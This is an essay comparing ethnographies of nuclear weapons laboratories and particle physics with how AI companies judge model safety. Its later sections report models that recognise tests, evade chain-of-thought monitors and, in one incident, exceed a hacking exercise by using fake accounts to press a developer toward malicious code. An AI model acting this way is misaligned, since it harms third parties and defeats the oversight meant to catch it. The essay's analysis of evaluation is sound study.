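Gusterson also offers himself as evidence. He had frequent nightmares about nuclear war when he arrived, and he told Dreifus that he gradually absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb and stopped having them. He had no clearance and no career at the laboratory to protect, so spending time with the scientists may have been enough to change what he feared. The end of the Cold War in the same years could also explain the change, since many people who had never met a weapons designer must have stopped having such nightmares too.

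### The nuclear test as an initiation

A young weapons designer worked as an apprentice until he got a nuclear test of his own. He had to compete with colleagues for one because review committees accepted only a few proposals. By the late 1980s, a test could cost $50 million and the United States ran about eighteen a year, while Livermore and Los Alamos each had around 8,000 employees.

A leading designer then spent up to eighteen months preparing. At the Nevada test site, crews lowered the device into a deep hole, along with instruments that would measure the explosion in the instant before it destroyed them, and then filled the hole. The designers retreated to the control room. The ground usually collapsed into a crater within a few hours of the explosion, and some designers still liked to visit their craters years later.

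Gusterson thinks this sequence made a designer a full member of the group. In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, he writes that "people were tested as much as weapons". The designer had predicted the explosion's power, and his colleagues could compare the prediction with the measurement. If he was right, he had shown good judgement in a way that was hard to dispute, and he could then train others.

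Gusterson also argues, more speculatively, that successful tests convinced designers "at a deep unconscious level" that they controlled the weapons. In each one, designers predicted the behavior of an enormous force and saw the result match their prediction. He calls the tests a symbolic simulation of deterrence, meaning that designers' confidence in the device carried over to the political system around it.

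As an argument this would be a mistake, because an explosion of the expected size is not evidence of how a frightened president will behave in a crisis. Gusterson claims only that people felt this way, but it is hard to see how to check a feeling he describes as unconscious. He also acknowledges that scientists just like to do experiments.

The end of American testing in 1992 provides a rough check on whether designers needed tests to feel safe around the bomb. If they did, those who joined later should have been more anxious. Gusterson told Dreifus that the younger designers were wistful about having missed something important, and that some designers spent weekends camping at the test site. He mentioned no new fear of the weapons. This suggests that the tests mattered more for designers' standing among colleagues than for their peace of mind.

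### Whether Livermore was typical

Rosenthal's interviews come from the two laboratories in New Mexico. Los Alamos designed weapons, as Livermore did, and Sandia engineered the systems around them. Gusterson thought Los Alamos somewhat more Republican than Livermore. Rosenthal's tone is much more hostile than Gusterson's, and LASG, which selected most of the extracts here, had good reason to choose ones that show the laboratories in a bad light.

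She complains that people at these laboratories never discussed the ethics of their work, but her interviews support what Gusterson found at Livermore. Many of the people she interviewed were full of moral qualms once she asked. LASG's *Work Atmosphere* describes a young Sandia scientist, working on nuclear waste, who saw a forklift go by with a missile on it and wondered what he was doing there. A young engineer turned down what he called a dream job because he thought the research would be applied to bombs.

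Many of the qualms in these extracts come from people who did not design weapons. Designers were more like the one who, according to Kirkus Reviews, told Rosenthal that his only regret was never having seen an above-ground test. Gusterson's theory predicts this difference, since only designers went through the full initiation. But the engineer who refused the dream job shows that people with qualms also kept themselves out of design groups, and that would produce the same pattern without any initiation.

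People further from the weapons coped in another way, by being unsure whether they worked on weapons at all. LASG's *Personal Ambivalence* describes a small group at Sandia that tested how materials respond to shock waves. Its technician thought three-quarters of the group's time went to weapons work. A recently hired physicist put his own share at about 5 percent, and an older colleague insisted that it was all basic research. A building maintenance supervisor at Los Alamos, who had never seen anything resembling a bomb, called himself a weapons worker because the place could not run without him. Publishers Weekly's review of the book, *At the Heart of the Bomb*, also notes this habit of seeing one's work as a small technical part of something larger.

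Rosenthal disagrees with Gusterson about whether the designers had a culture. The designers told her they did, but when she asked what it consisted of, they could name only responsible work habits and a rule against delaying a scheduled test. She concluded that the culture was a fiction and that the urgency before a test was ordinary deadline pressure.

Rosenthal's method was poorly suited to the question. Traweek's physicists could not have listed the habits that made up their culture either, because they took those habits for good thinking. But the deadlines Rosenthal describes do explain the sleepless weeks before a test without reference to ritual, though not why designers went camping at the test site when there were no more deadlines.

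### Designers, protesters and the question of who was right

Gusterson also studied the antinuclear movement and argued that a culture had formed its members too. Activists learned to dwell on the gut feeling of vulnerability that weapons designers learned to set aside. Doctors were important to the movement because they could describe in detail what a bomb would do to a human body. In his view, neither the designers nor the activists had simply looked at the facts. In a passage quoted on a library page about him, he writes that anthropology can show the "simultaneous plausibility and arbitrariness" of several ways of understanding the world.

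Paul Loeb, who had written his own book about atomic workers, objected in his review for MIT Technology Review that Gusterson had misunderstood the activists. Those Loeb had interviewed persisted because they felt responsible for the world they would leave behind, not because they feared their own deaths.

Loeb's more serious complaint was that Gusterson confused respecting people's stories with giving up moral judgement. In Loeb's view, the designers were either right that the country had no other course, or wrong and too invested in their work to see it. Loeb thought they were wrong, and that an author who only describes how each side came to its beliefs avoids the question.

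The best reply is that how people came to believe something is a separate question from whether it is true, and Gusterson's two years in Livermore equipped him to answer only the first. Whether deterrence kept the peace depends on what Soviet leaders would otherwise have done, which nobody could learn from weapons designers in California. Treating both sides alike also let each check his account. The nine people whose comments he printed at the end of the book included laboratory workers, local church leaders and activists.

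His findings bear indirectly on the argument. If the laboratory would have produced confident designers whether or not deterrence worked, their confidence is no evidence that it did. Likewise, if the activists would have been afraid either way, their fear is no evidence that it didn't. A reader who accepts both points has to judge each side by its reasons rather than its certainty, but can still believe there is a right answer.

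This reply doesn't justify the word "arbitrariness", which suggests that neither view had better support. Gusterson doesn't seem to have believed that himself. He was angry about the treaty, and he ended his TEDx talk by asking the audience whether they shared the scientists' faith that the missiles would stay in their silos.

### The reasons AI researchers give

Some people who build frontier AI think it could do enormous harm. Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has been asking them why they do it. Zershaaneh Qureshi of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed her about this on June 4, 2026. Sun spoke off the record with researchers from the leading companies, some of them friends and others strangers, for about an hour each. She doesn't say how many she spoke with, so words like "most" in her account are impressions.

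Sun often heard the argument that rivals would build the technology anyway, which is the reasoning closest to that used in the weapons laboratories. On this view, a worried person does more good by staying and making the technology safer.

A woman who engineered weapons at Los Alamos gave Rosenthal nearly the same argument. The Russians and the Chinese were going full tilt, she said, and badly made bombs would kill people too, so she might as well do the work and do it right. Then she stopped shuffling her papers and said it was probably a cop-out. A Sandia engineer admitted that he did weapons work, but said he could make other people feel better about it by pointing out that most of his components made the weapons safer, an argument that will sound familiar to anyone who works on AI safety.

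The race argument is weaker for AI in one respect. According to deterrence theory, a second country's bombs cancel the danger from the first country's, because each side can retaliate. A second company's AI model doesn't cancel the danger from the first in this way, and if the fear is that people will lose control of a powerful system, it adds another chance for that to happen. The careful company has to do good in some other way, perhaps by developing safety methods that its rivals adopt or by winning customers from a more reckless competitor. People can check whether these things happen in the industry.

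The benefits AI researchers hope for also depend on people using the product. The most common justification Sun heard was that if AI goes well, it will cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from demeaning work. Designers at Livermore could say that nobody would ever use what they made. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about a "doctrine of development without deployment" among Cold War scientists. AI companies release their models to the public, so their staff can't rely on that doctrine and have to argue that the benefits will outweigh the harms they expect.

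The AI researchers Sun spoke to expect serious harms from AI and talk about them. When she asked what they would advise an average 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea. They said it was a scary time and there might not be many jobs left. She adds that it is not uncommon for researchers at AI companies to put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 10 percent. Gusterson attributed weapons scientists' lack of fear to a training in calm. Sun's researchers are afraid and go to work anyway, so that kind of training is probably not what keeps them there.

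Sun met young workers who joined AI companies because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass", people with no wealth in an economy where AI does the work. They thought shares in a leading company would protect them. Weapons scientists had good pay and pensions, but they did not expect to need the money to protect themselves from what they built.

The phrase "permanent underclass" is partly a joke. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Truex says his own interview with Sun covers which parts of this talk are real and which are tongue-in-cheek. Sun told Qureshi that most people do not literally believe in a permanent underclass, but that she takes the joke seriously because it affects where they choose to work. A friend in a doctoral programme at Berkeley told her that about half the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to get jobs at AI companies.

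Sun also met a few influential people who did not mind if AI took over from humans. One said he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. She stresses that this is a minority view. Gusterson found a similar attitude among a few evangelical designers at the weapons laboratories, who believed their work was part of God's plan to dissolve the earth in fire. He found them the most troubling people to get to know.

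## How weapons laboratories judged untested weapons reliable

Designers who were morally comfortable with building nuclear weapons still had to assure the government that the weapons would explode if a president gave the order. Deterrence depended on that assurance, since leaders who doubted their own warheads could hardly threaten anyone with them. For almost half a century the laboratories based it on nuclear tests, but after 1992 they had to keep providing it without testing.

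The anthropologist Laura McNamara observed how Los Alamos judged untested weapons reliable. She arrived as a doctoral student in 1997 and spent six years there as a participant observer and researcher. The title of her study, *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara 2006), comes from a senior engineer who opposed limits on testing in the late 1980s. He used to point to a map of Nevada and tell his colleagues that truth came from there.

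### What the tests had proved

During the Cold War, the laboratories designed a weapon, tested it, refined it, put it into the stockpile and started on the next one. Designers at Los Alamos began preparing for a test by issuing a document called a design release. Hundreds of people, including machinists, radiochemists, drillers and crane operators, then worked on the test, sometimes for several years. McNamara is sure that no single person ever understood everything about conducting a test. Specialists had to know whose work they could rely on, and newcomers learned this by working alongside experts, who gradually gave them more responsibility.

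Weapons tests were too expensive to run often enough to measure each weapon's failure rate. To be 95 percent sure that a design works at least 99 times in 100, an engineer needs about 300 successes in a row. At the late Cold War rate of eighteen tests a year, that would have taken nearly seventeen years, even if the country had tested nothing else, and the military wanted the next weapon long before then.

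The military trusted the designers' record with many different weapons. McNamara quotes Paul White, a policy analyst at Los Alamos, who wrote in 1987 that leaders' belief in the weapons rested solely on scientists' assurances and credibility. Although a team with a good record can still build a dud, these designers had repeatedly predicted an explosion and then seen it measured, so their record was some evidence that their judgment could be trusted.

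### Certifying without explosions

Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992 through the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. Los Alamos conducted its last test, Divider, on September 23 of that year. Crews left other experiments half assembled in the desert. Between 1993 and 1996 the laboratory hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left.

Science Based Stockpile Stewardship, the programme that replaced nuclear testing, brought the weapons laboratories several billion dollars a year. John Browne, a former director of Los Alamos, described a shift from designing, testing and producing weapons to surveillance, evaluation and response. Staff inspected ageing warheads, worked out whether the changes they found mattered, and replaced parts. Every year the laboratories had to certify all seven types of weapon still in the stockpile.

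Engineers at Sandia could still test most of the non-nuclear components, and physicists in Nevada could run subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The nuclear parts were harder to test because they work only as a whole. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion (the primary) compresses and heats a second stage (the secondary) until fusion begins. If the primary is somewhat too weak, the secondary may not ignite, and the explosion will then be many times smaller than planned.

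For the full explosion, designers had to rely on computer simulation and old test results. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories about the simulation programs for a 1995 article, which became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. A modern American program had between 100,000 and a million lines of code. Designers said that all the programs relied on approximations. One estimated that the programs explained 95 percent of physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent.

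Boosting, in which designers inject fusion gases into the primary to intensify its chain reaction, caused the most trouble. The gases begin to fuse only after the fission explosion is under way, so designers could learn little about boosting from laboratory experiments. In the past, a nuclear test would have shown whether a program modeled it correctly.

From about 2000 the laboratories developed a more formal method, quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which compares the two. For example, if a secondary needs at least 5 units of energy from the primary and the simulation predicts 8, the margin is 3. If ageing and errors in the simulation could shift the result by 1 unit, the margin is three times the uncertainty and the designers can feel comfortable. If they could shift it by 4, which is more than the margin, the weapon might fail.

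The arithmetic is easy to check, but someone still has to judge how wrong the simulation could be, including through effects nobody has thought of. A Livermore publication called QMU a "better way of certifying the nuclear stockpile" than testing, because it makes staff look for gaps in their understanding. Livermore had an obvious interest in making that claim. Still, the method lets sceptical colleagues see which number to dispute, which they can't do when a senior designer simply vouches for a weapon.

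The laboratories also hoped to build a new warhead with much larger margins. Its sponsors said the laboratories had been certifying weapons they had already built, and would now design one that they could certify. Congress gave the project $25 million for study in 2006 but stopped funding it a few years later.

### How the community kept its confidence

McNamara came to Los Alamos to study how people there talked about diversity, but changed her topic because of the jokes they made when they learned she was an anthropologist. A physicist told her he could see why she would want to study a bunch of relics, and an engineer said he kept forgetting that he and his colleagues were dinosaurs. Another engineer, whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests, asked her seriously how to save a dying culture.

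A senior designer whom she calls Robert had a more practical worry about who would now certify the experts. He said that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had only ever had nuclear tests to show who was good.

The laboratories tried to preserve what the older staff knew by scanning documents, archiving drawings and filming veterans discussing old projects. McNamara doubted this would achieve much. She once spent a couple of hours with a retired man who was annotating data from a 1980s test. He explained that many things could affect the data's quality and that someone without test experience might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said. His notes would help only if a later scientist had a reason to use that data and enough experience to follow them.

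McNamara thought training programmes did more good, partly for reasons that had little to do with their technical content. Los Alamos ran a two-year classified course for new designers, called TITANS, with a thesis and an oral defence. The lecturers mixed physics with stories about colleagues who had rescued a hopeless design or embarrassed themselves. A young man who had come from high-energy physics told her that he was "learning the lore" and that there were ways things were done and ways they were not.

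The new designer was learning what experienced designers would accept as a good argument about a warhead, and becoming one of the people who make such arguments. McNamara concludes that this shared identity and practice, along with the data, sustained confidence in the weapons. New designers shared the veterans' belief in deterrence, so they cared whether the weapons worked, and the veterans showed them what taking responsibility for a weapon meant.

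McNamara's evidence is good on how the community kept producing confidence in the weapons. It is weaker evidence of whether that confidence was justified, since the same stories would have made the young man feel he belonged even if the simulations had been badly wrong. McNamara was also closer to the institution than Gusterson had been. She went through orientation at Los Alamos as a new employee, and the chapter came out as a Sandia document. Her position gave her access to classes and conversations inside the laboratory, but it may also have made her more inclined to see a healthy community.

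### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge had led them to expect more trouble. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have not put fully into words and perhaps cannot. Most people who ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. Such knowledge disappears if its holders stop practising and train no successors, whereas explicit knowledge, such as an equation or a drawing, can survive in a library.

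The wartime history of Los Alamos supports the view that building atomic bombs takes a lot of practical skill. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures that contained the basic idea of the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's first director, had guessed a year earlier that three experienced men and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. By the end of the war the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the unexpected work went into tasks such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at every point at once. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill had turned out to matter as much as nuclear physics.

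MacKenzie and Spinardi found that Soviet and British scientists began by trying to reproduce an American design, but ended up doing something closer to inventing the bomb again. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for, say, two generations, anyone who wanted them would have to reinvent them, so in this limited sense the weapons could be "uninvented".

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified this argument, noting that later builders would know roughly how hard the task was, could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and might find a simpler route to a crude weapon. They also thought some uninvention could happen by accident, as designers with test experience retired and left judgements about ageing warheads to people without that experience.

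McNamara replied that the weapons programmes were remarkably healthy nearly fifteen years after the moratorium began. Many experienced designers had left, but the laboratories were recruiting, Congress was considering a new warhead, and nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the deterrent. She thought MacKenzie and Spinardi had focused too narrowly on individual skills and underestimated a committed community's ability to develop new ones.

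This rebuttal is weaker than it looks, because fifteen years is well short of two generations and the veterans who taught TITANS had learned from real explosions. Her signs of health are measures of money, recruits and reputation, none of which would change if designers were slowly getting worse at judging a warhead. Both sides could be right, since tacit knowledge might be disappearing while confidence holds up, and people inside the laboratories would find that hard to notice without a nuclear test.

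Gusterson's essay *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005) suggests the decline began earlier. He distinguishes three generations of designers. The first came from other parts of physics and worked out the basic ideas. The second apprenticed under them and mostly refined their ideas, using regular tests to correct the refinements. The third arrived around the end of testing and works with simulations. Gusterson calls the process involution, a term the anthropologist Clifford Geertz used for Javanese rice farming, where people put increasingly elaborate effort into an old pattern for shrinking gains.

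MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews fit this account, since some laboratory staff told them that design had become bureaucratic and even "dull" by the 1980s, while testing continued. Several of Gusterson's interviewees at Livermore found stewardship boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds". McNamara noticed little boredom among the designers she met at Los Alamos. The laboratories may have differed, but some of the designers she observed had also signed up for two more years of training, which bored people rarely do.

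### How an AI company decides that a model is safe

AI companies have to make a similar judgement before they release a model. They can test how it writes code or responds to a dangerous request, but they can't safely create the situation that worries them most, in which a model has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and nobody can stop it. Staff have to infer from other evidence what it would do.

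Anthropic set out its inference in a document of 186 pages, which the explainer *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* divides into three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company says it is very unlikely that its models have a severe and general form of this that nobody has noticed. It offers four grounds:

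- its experience with earlier models
- experiments with training processes designed to go wrong
- the way it trained the current models
- its tests of the models themselves

The appeal to earlier models is an argument from track record, which a weapons designer would recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that the argument has a weakness, because models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger. The company also had its own AI, Claude, review the assessment, and included that review. If confidence comes partly from a community, as McNamara thought, an ethnographer at Anthropic would have to find out how much weight staff give to the opinion of the AI they are judging.

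METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, checked the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

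This kind of reason weakens as models become more capable, whereas each successful test strengthened the designers' record. The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

METR had much better access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models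 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much like the leaders White described, readers have to decide whether they trust the experts.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that nobody can build safety standards on opaque judgement. She points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. QMU is an encouraging precedent, because it turned some of the designers' private judgement into numbers that colleagues could dispute. But the weapons laboratories could check their methods against the records of about a thousand American nuclear tests, and AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes.

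### When a model can recognise a test

AI models differ from warheads most clearly in how often they can be tested. The weapons laboratories could not explode a warhead after 1992, while an AI company can run a model thousands of times in an afternoon under different conditions. In this respect, AI developers should have a much easier job.

Their difficulty is that a model may recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Reading this reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, so each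 finding makes the other more serious.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores on alignment tests now indicate that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. He may be right, but an equally well-behaved model would also produce similar scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is the case.

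A dispute over an Anthropic model shows how hard this can be to settle. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Tests can still catch bad behaviour, then. But newer models behaved better, and according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

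More runs of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement. Three hundred runs without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 1 percent, but only in conditions that the model can't distinguish from the test. Weapons designers had few tests, but they did not have this problem, because a device buried in Nevada could not detect that it was being tested and change its behavior.

The laboratories also had the advantage that a deterrent works if leaders on both sides believe in it. The confidence that McNamara watched people produce was therefore useful even if some warheads had decayed. An AI company's confidence in a model does not make the model safe, and may do harm if it leads staff to watch the model less closely.

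Robert's question about who certifies the experts is therefore more pressing at an AI company. Weapons designers earned their standing by making predictions that an explosion could prove wrong. An observer at an AI company could check whether the people who approve a model's release write down beforehand how they expect it to behave, and whether anyone loses influence when it behaves differently.

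## How particle physicists are trained, ranked and given machine time

Designers at Livermore proved themselves with nuclear tests, but review committees approved only a few. The particle physicists in Traweek's *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* took pride in working at laboratories that did no secret research, but they also had to compete for time on an expensive machine. Traweek found that this competition affected how they trained students, whom they trusted and what they thought a good physicist was like.

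### Why time on the machine was scarce

An accelerator drives a beam of subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light. Physicists steer the beam into a target or into another beam, and a detector records the resulting particles. When the beam is down, nobody collects data. Only a handful of machines reached the energies at which new particles might turn up, so a group that lost its time on one could seldom get equivalent time on another.

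SLAC's founders promised outside physicists fair access and set up advisory committees to keep that promise. But most experiments there relied on a few large detectors, and resident physicists had committed years of their careers to building them. An outsider with a good idea usually needed those residents' goodwill as well as a committee's approval.

*Beamtimes and Lifetimes* pairs beam time in its title with the physicists' own time, which is also scarce. Suppose a postdoc, a researcher on a short contract after the doctorate, has three years to establish a reputation, and a fault delays his experiment by one. The laboratory can reschedule the beam, but he has lost a third of the time he had. Traweek found that people throughout the community dreaded losing time. She called this dread a mirror image of the physicists' picture of the universe, in which the basic laws never change.

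### What each stage of a career rewarded

Freie Universität Berlin's lesson plan *Career Stages and their shifting Challenges*, based on Traweek's chapter about careers, lists five stages: undergraduate, graduate student, postdoc, group leader and senior "statesman". Each stage had its own fears and unwritten rules, and behaviour praised at one stage could hold someone back at the next.

Undergraduates learned from textbooks that presented physics as settled. Their teachers looked for skill in analogy, the ability to see that a new problem resembles one already solved, even before understanding every detail. Graduate students joined an experiment, where they needed patience and care, but found as postdocs that these were no longer enough.

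Officially, a postdoc was a cooperative member of a team. But senior physicists told stories in which the people who competed hardest and broke the rules succeeded, and they thought this was both fair and good for physics. A postdoc who believed the official description could become known as merely a useful worker, while one who took the stories too literally could annoy the group leader whose recommendation he needed. Most postdocs did not get a lasting job in the field, and nobody told them plainly what would have helped.

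Group leaders traded students and postdocs with one another. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Traweek compares these exchanges to marriages that tie families together. A leader who places a former student in another group gains an ally and a source of news there.

American physicists were sure that the best people ended up in the best places. Some of them said that "knowledge trickles down and students percolate up". They took low rank as a sign of low merit, which made the ranking very hard to challenge, because they gave little weight to the opinion of anyone at a minor university. These accounts also came from people who had succeeded. A talented postdoc who lost out because his detector broke, and then left the field, would probably have given a different account.

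### News that travelled by talk

The physicists in Traweek's book rarely read journals. *Beams of particles and papers* (Delfanti, 2016) summarises Traweek's argument that they regarded published work as settled and therefore uninteresting. A result could be out of date within months, so a physicist who waited for the journal was already behind. They scanned preprints, the drafts that laboratories mailed to one another before publication, mainly to see who was working on what. For anything important they relied on conversation, which Traweek calls gossip.

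Relying on gossip and preprints put physicists outside the main laboratories at a disadvantage that had nothing to do with their ability. Anyone with access to a library could read a journal, but people heard gossip only if someone wanted to tell them. Preprints cost money to copy and post, so rich departments sent out more of them, and prestigious departments received more.

The internet has changed part of what Traweek described. Delfanti interviewed twenty particle physicists in Italy and California in 2015, when nearly everything written in the field appeared on arXiv, a free online archive started in 1991. Talk still mattered, but he argues that posting papers had become the way physicists showed colleagues that they existed and were productive. This was especially hard for experimentalists in collaborations of hundreds or thousands, which list their authors alphabetically. The interviews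 suggest that Traweek's account of print describes the 1970s and 1980s better than it describes physics now, though twenty interviews can't show how much influence has moved from talk to the archive.

### What the second country made visible

By the time she wrote the book, Traweek had known SLAC for so long that its habits no longer struck her as odd. Mikami (2021) explains in *The Value of the Map and the Place of STS* that she went to Japan partly so that the Americans would seem strange to her again.

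The SLAC group she described could regularly tinker with its detector, which helped it rule out other explanations for what it saw. If an odd signal persisted after the physicists changed the suspect part, it was less likely to come from an equipment fault. At KEK, the builders designed their detector for stability. They were funded on the assumption that it would run for many years, and their dealings with component suppliers made improvised changes difficult.

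The way a group tested its results depended partly on who had paid for its equipment and who had made it. Physicists at both SLAC and KEK were careful, but they worked under different budgets and with different suppliers. An ethnographer who had seen only SLAC might have concluded that careful experimenters tinker with their equipment everywhere.

The laboratories also staffed their groups differently. Japanese physicists worked within the koza system, in which a professor heads a small permanent group. Members could expect to work together for life and be promoted in a known order, and they seldom changed institutions. Americans moved often and competed at every step. They told Traweek that science is not a democracy, and that physicists should have neither an equal vote on its goals nor equal access to a laboratory's resources. Most of the Japanese physicists assumed that they should have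 both. Giving the most to the strongest groups was partly an American preference, though SLAC's physicists had thought of it as just part of doing good physics.

The differences this comparison finds between Japan and the United States could partly be differences between a struggling new laboratory and an established one. KEK was founded only in 1971, and its accelerator was unfinished when Traweek visited in 1976. Japanese universities were trying to stop graduate students from earning degrees for research there. Fermilab was also young at the time and could have served as a check, but the book covers it in much less detail.

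Mikami writes that the physicists at KEK were also studying her, hoping to learn how the leading laboratories managed their resources. Some used her presence as an excuse to speak English, which let them discuss sensitive matters involving their seniors without openly confronting them. He doubts that anyone could repeat her work in Japan today, because scientists there now tend to see researchers who study science as assessors who might harm their reputations.

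### Who the unwritten rules kept out

Traweek called particle physics "a culture of no culture". Its members believed that their standards came from nature and logic and didn't depend on nationality, sex or temperament. In practice, American physicists expected a colleague to be competitive, haughty and slightly unconventional. One group leader said that convincing others of one's results took great confidence and aggression. Because the physicists didn't see these manners as a local custom, they could mistake a quieter person for a weaker physicist.

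Almost no women worked in the field. American physicists admired independence and fierce competition, which they associated with men. If Traweek had stopped there, a reader could have concluded that physics needs aggressive people and that women would do better by learning to be more aggressive.

The Japanese physicists valued teamwork, mutual dependence and the ability to develop younger group members. Many Americans would have called these feminine virtues, but in Japan people thought women had too little training in them. Physicists in the two countries admired nearly opposite qualities, and in each country people credited those qualities to men. This makes it hard to believe that women were missing from physics because they lacked a temperament it requires.

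Traweek's account does not establish how much these ideals mattered compared with hiring practices, childcare or what girls learned at school. Her evidence is what physicists said and did around her, and she could hardly observe the women who had never applied.

Men working on the same experiment also had different ideas of how a man shows authority. In her later interview, Traweek recalls young men from places such as Paris, Tokyo and Rio in the same collaboration, each trying to sound authoritative in the way he had learned at home and not quite understanding the others.

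### What reviewers objected to

The harshest review came from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who had helped start the ethnographic study of laboratories. In Latour (1990), *Postmodern?*, he calls Traweek's book light and nicely written, but complains that it never connects the physics to the way physicists organise themselves. He blames a theory she took from Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, which holds that a people's picture of the cosmos reflects its social order. Latour thinks this theory treats society and knowledge as separate things and then merely notes a resemblance between them. Physicists build machines that can surprise them, and he argues that having such machines changes a society in ways a theory of reflection cannot explain.

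He is right about the mirror. Journalists also dread losing time, and they don't believe in a timeless universe, so we don't need cosmology to explain the dread. A shortage of beam time and permanent jobs would produce it anyway. But the findings about careers, gossip and women don't depend on Durkheim. Latour himself thought the chapter on detectors was the most original in the book, and it shows how funding and suppliers affect the way physicists do experiments.

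Latour expected the book to please physicists, but the columnist of Science Musings (1992) thought it left out what the physicist Victor Weisskopf called the "joy of insight". On this view, people put up with the competition because they want to know how nature works, and an account focused on status misses their main motive. Both the columnist and Latour found too little physics in the book. The Los Angeles Times reviewer, however, admired it for showing how human the enterprise was.

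Later testimony from inside the field supports the picture of rivalry within officially cooperative teams. Physics World's *Clash of the particle people* reviews a book by Tommaso Dorigo, a physicist who worked on CDF, one of the two big experiments at Fermilab's Tevatron accelerator. Dorigo describes factions that stalled colleagues' new ideas with repeated requests for further checks, and scripts that tied up computing resources so that other groups could not work. He was a participant and, according to the reviewer, enjoys sharing gossip, so we can't judge from his book how common such sabotage was.

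### Computing power as a rationed good

Computing had become another resource that physicists at CDF competed for, and it is the main one at AI companies. Someone with an idea for training a model needs specialised chips to test it, much as Traweek's physicists needed beam time.

The clearest figures on how AI companies divide their chips come from China, where US export controls have made the best chips scarce. Kevin Xu, a technology writer, toured Chinese labs in spring 2026 with a group of researchers and writers. He reports in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that some labs give 60% of their chips to research, 20% to pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and 20% to post-training, which turns it into a usable product. Others give research about half. The hosts were astonished to hear roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher, though Xu is sure that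 OpenAI's researchers complain of a shortage too.

Access to chips at an AI company is only partly comparable to beam time. Physicists had a large say in who got beam time, through committees that drew on the wider field. In a company, managers allocate the chips and need not explain their decisions to outsiders. Physicists who lost a slot usually lost it to other physicists, but AI researchers can also lose chips to paying customers, because the same hardware can run finished models. A researcher's shortage of chips may therefore reflect low standing in the company or simply high customer demand that month.

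Chips are also easier to divide. Nobody can produce a heavy particle with a tenth of the necessary energy, but AI researchers can often try an idea on a small model first. I expect the fiercest competition to be over the few very large training runs, and over whose ideas go into them. Nathan Lambert, who was on the same tour as Xu, has heard of American labs having to pay off a top researcher to stop him complaining that his idea was not in the final model, though Lambert isn't sure the story is exactly true.

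An ethnographer at an AI lab could ask questions similar to Traweek's that can't be answered from a company's chart of how it divides its chips. Do researchers apply for chips in writing, or does it help more to know the right manager? What happens to a team's allocation after its last experiment failed? Do older staff tell newcomers admiring stories about someone who took computing time without permission and turned out to be right?

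Talk may matter as much in AI as it did in physics. People at more than one Chinese lab told Xu that looking for ideas at academic conferences had become a waste of time, because papers take too long to be selected. But a researcher at an AI company may also rely on gossip because her competitors have published nothing, to protect commercial secrets.

### A short tour of Chinese AI labs

Lambert leads post-training work at the Allen Institute for AI, according to AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*. His impressions of the tour, published in May 2026 in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, show what comparing countries might reveal about AI companies and how easily a short comparison can go wrong.

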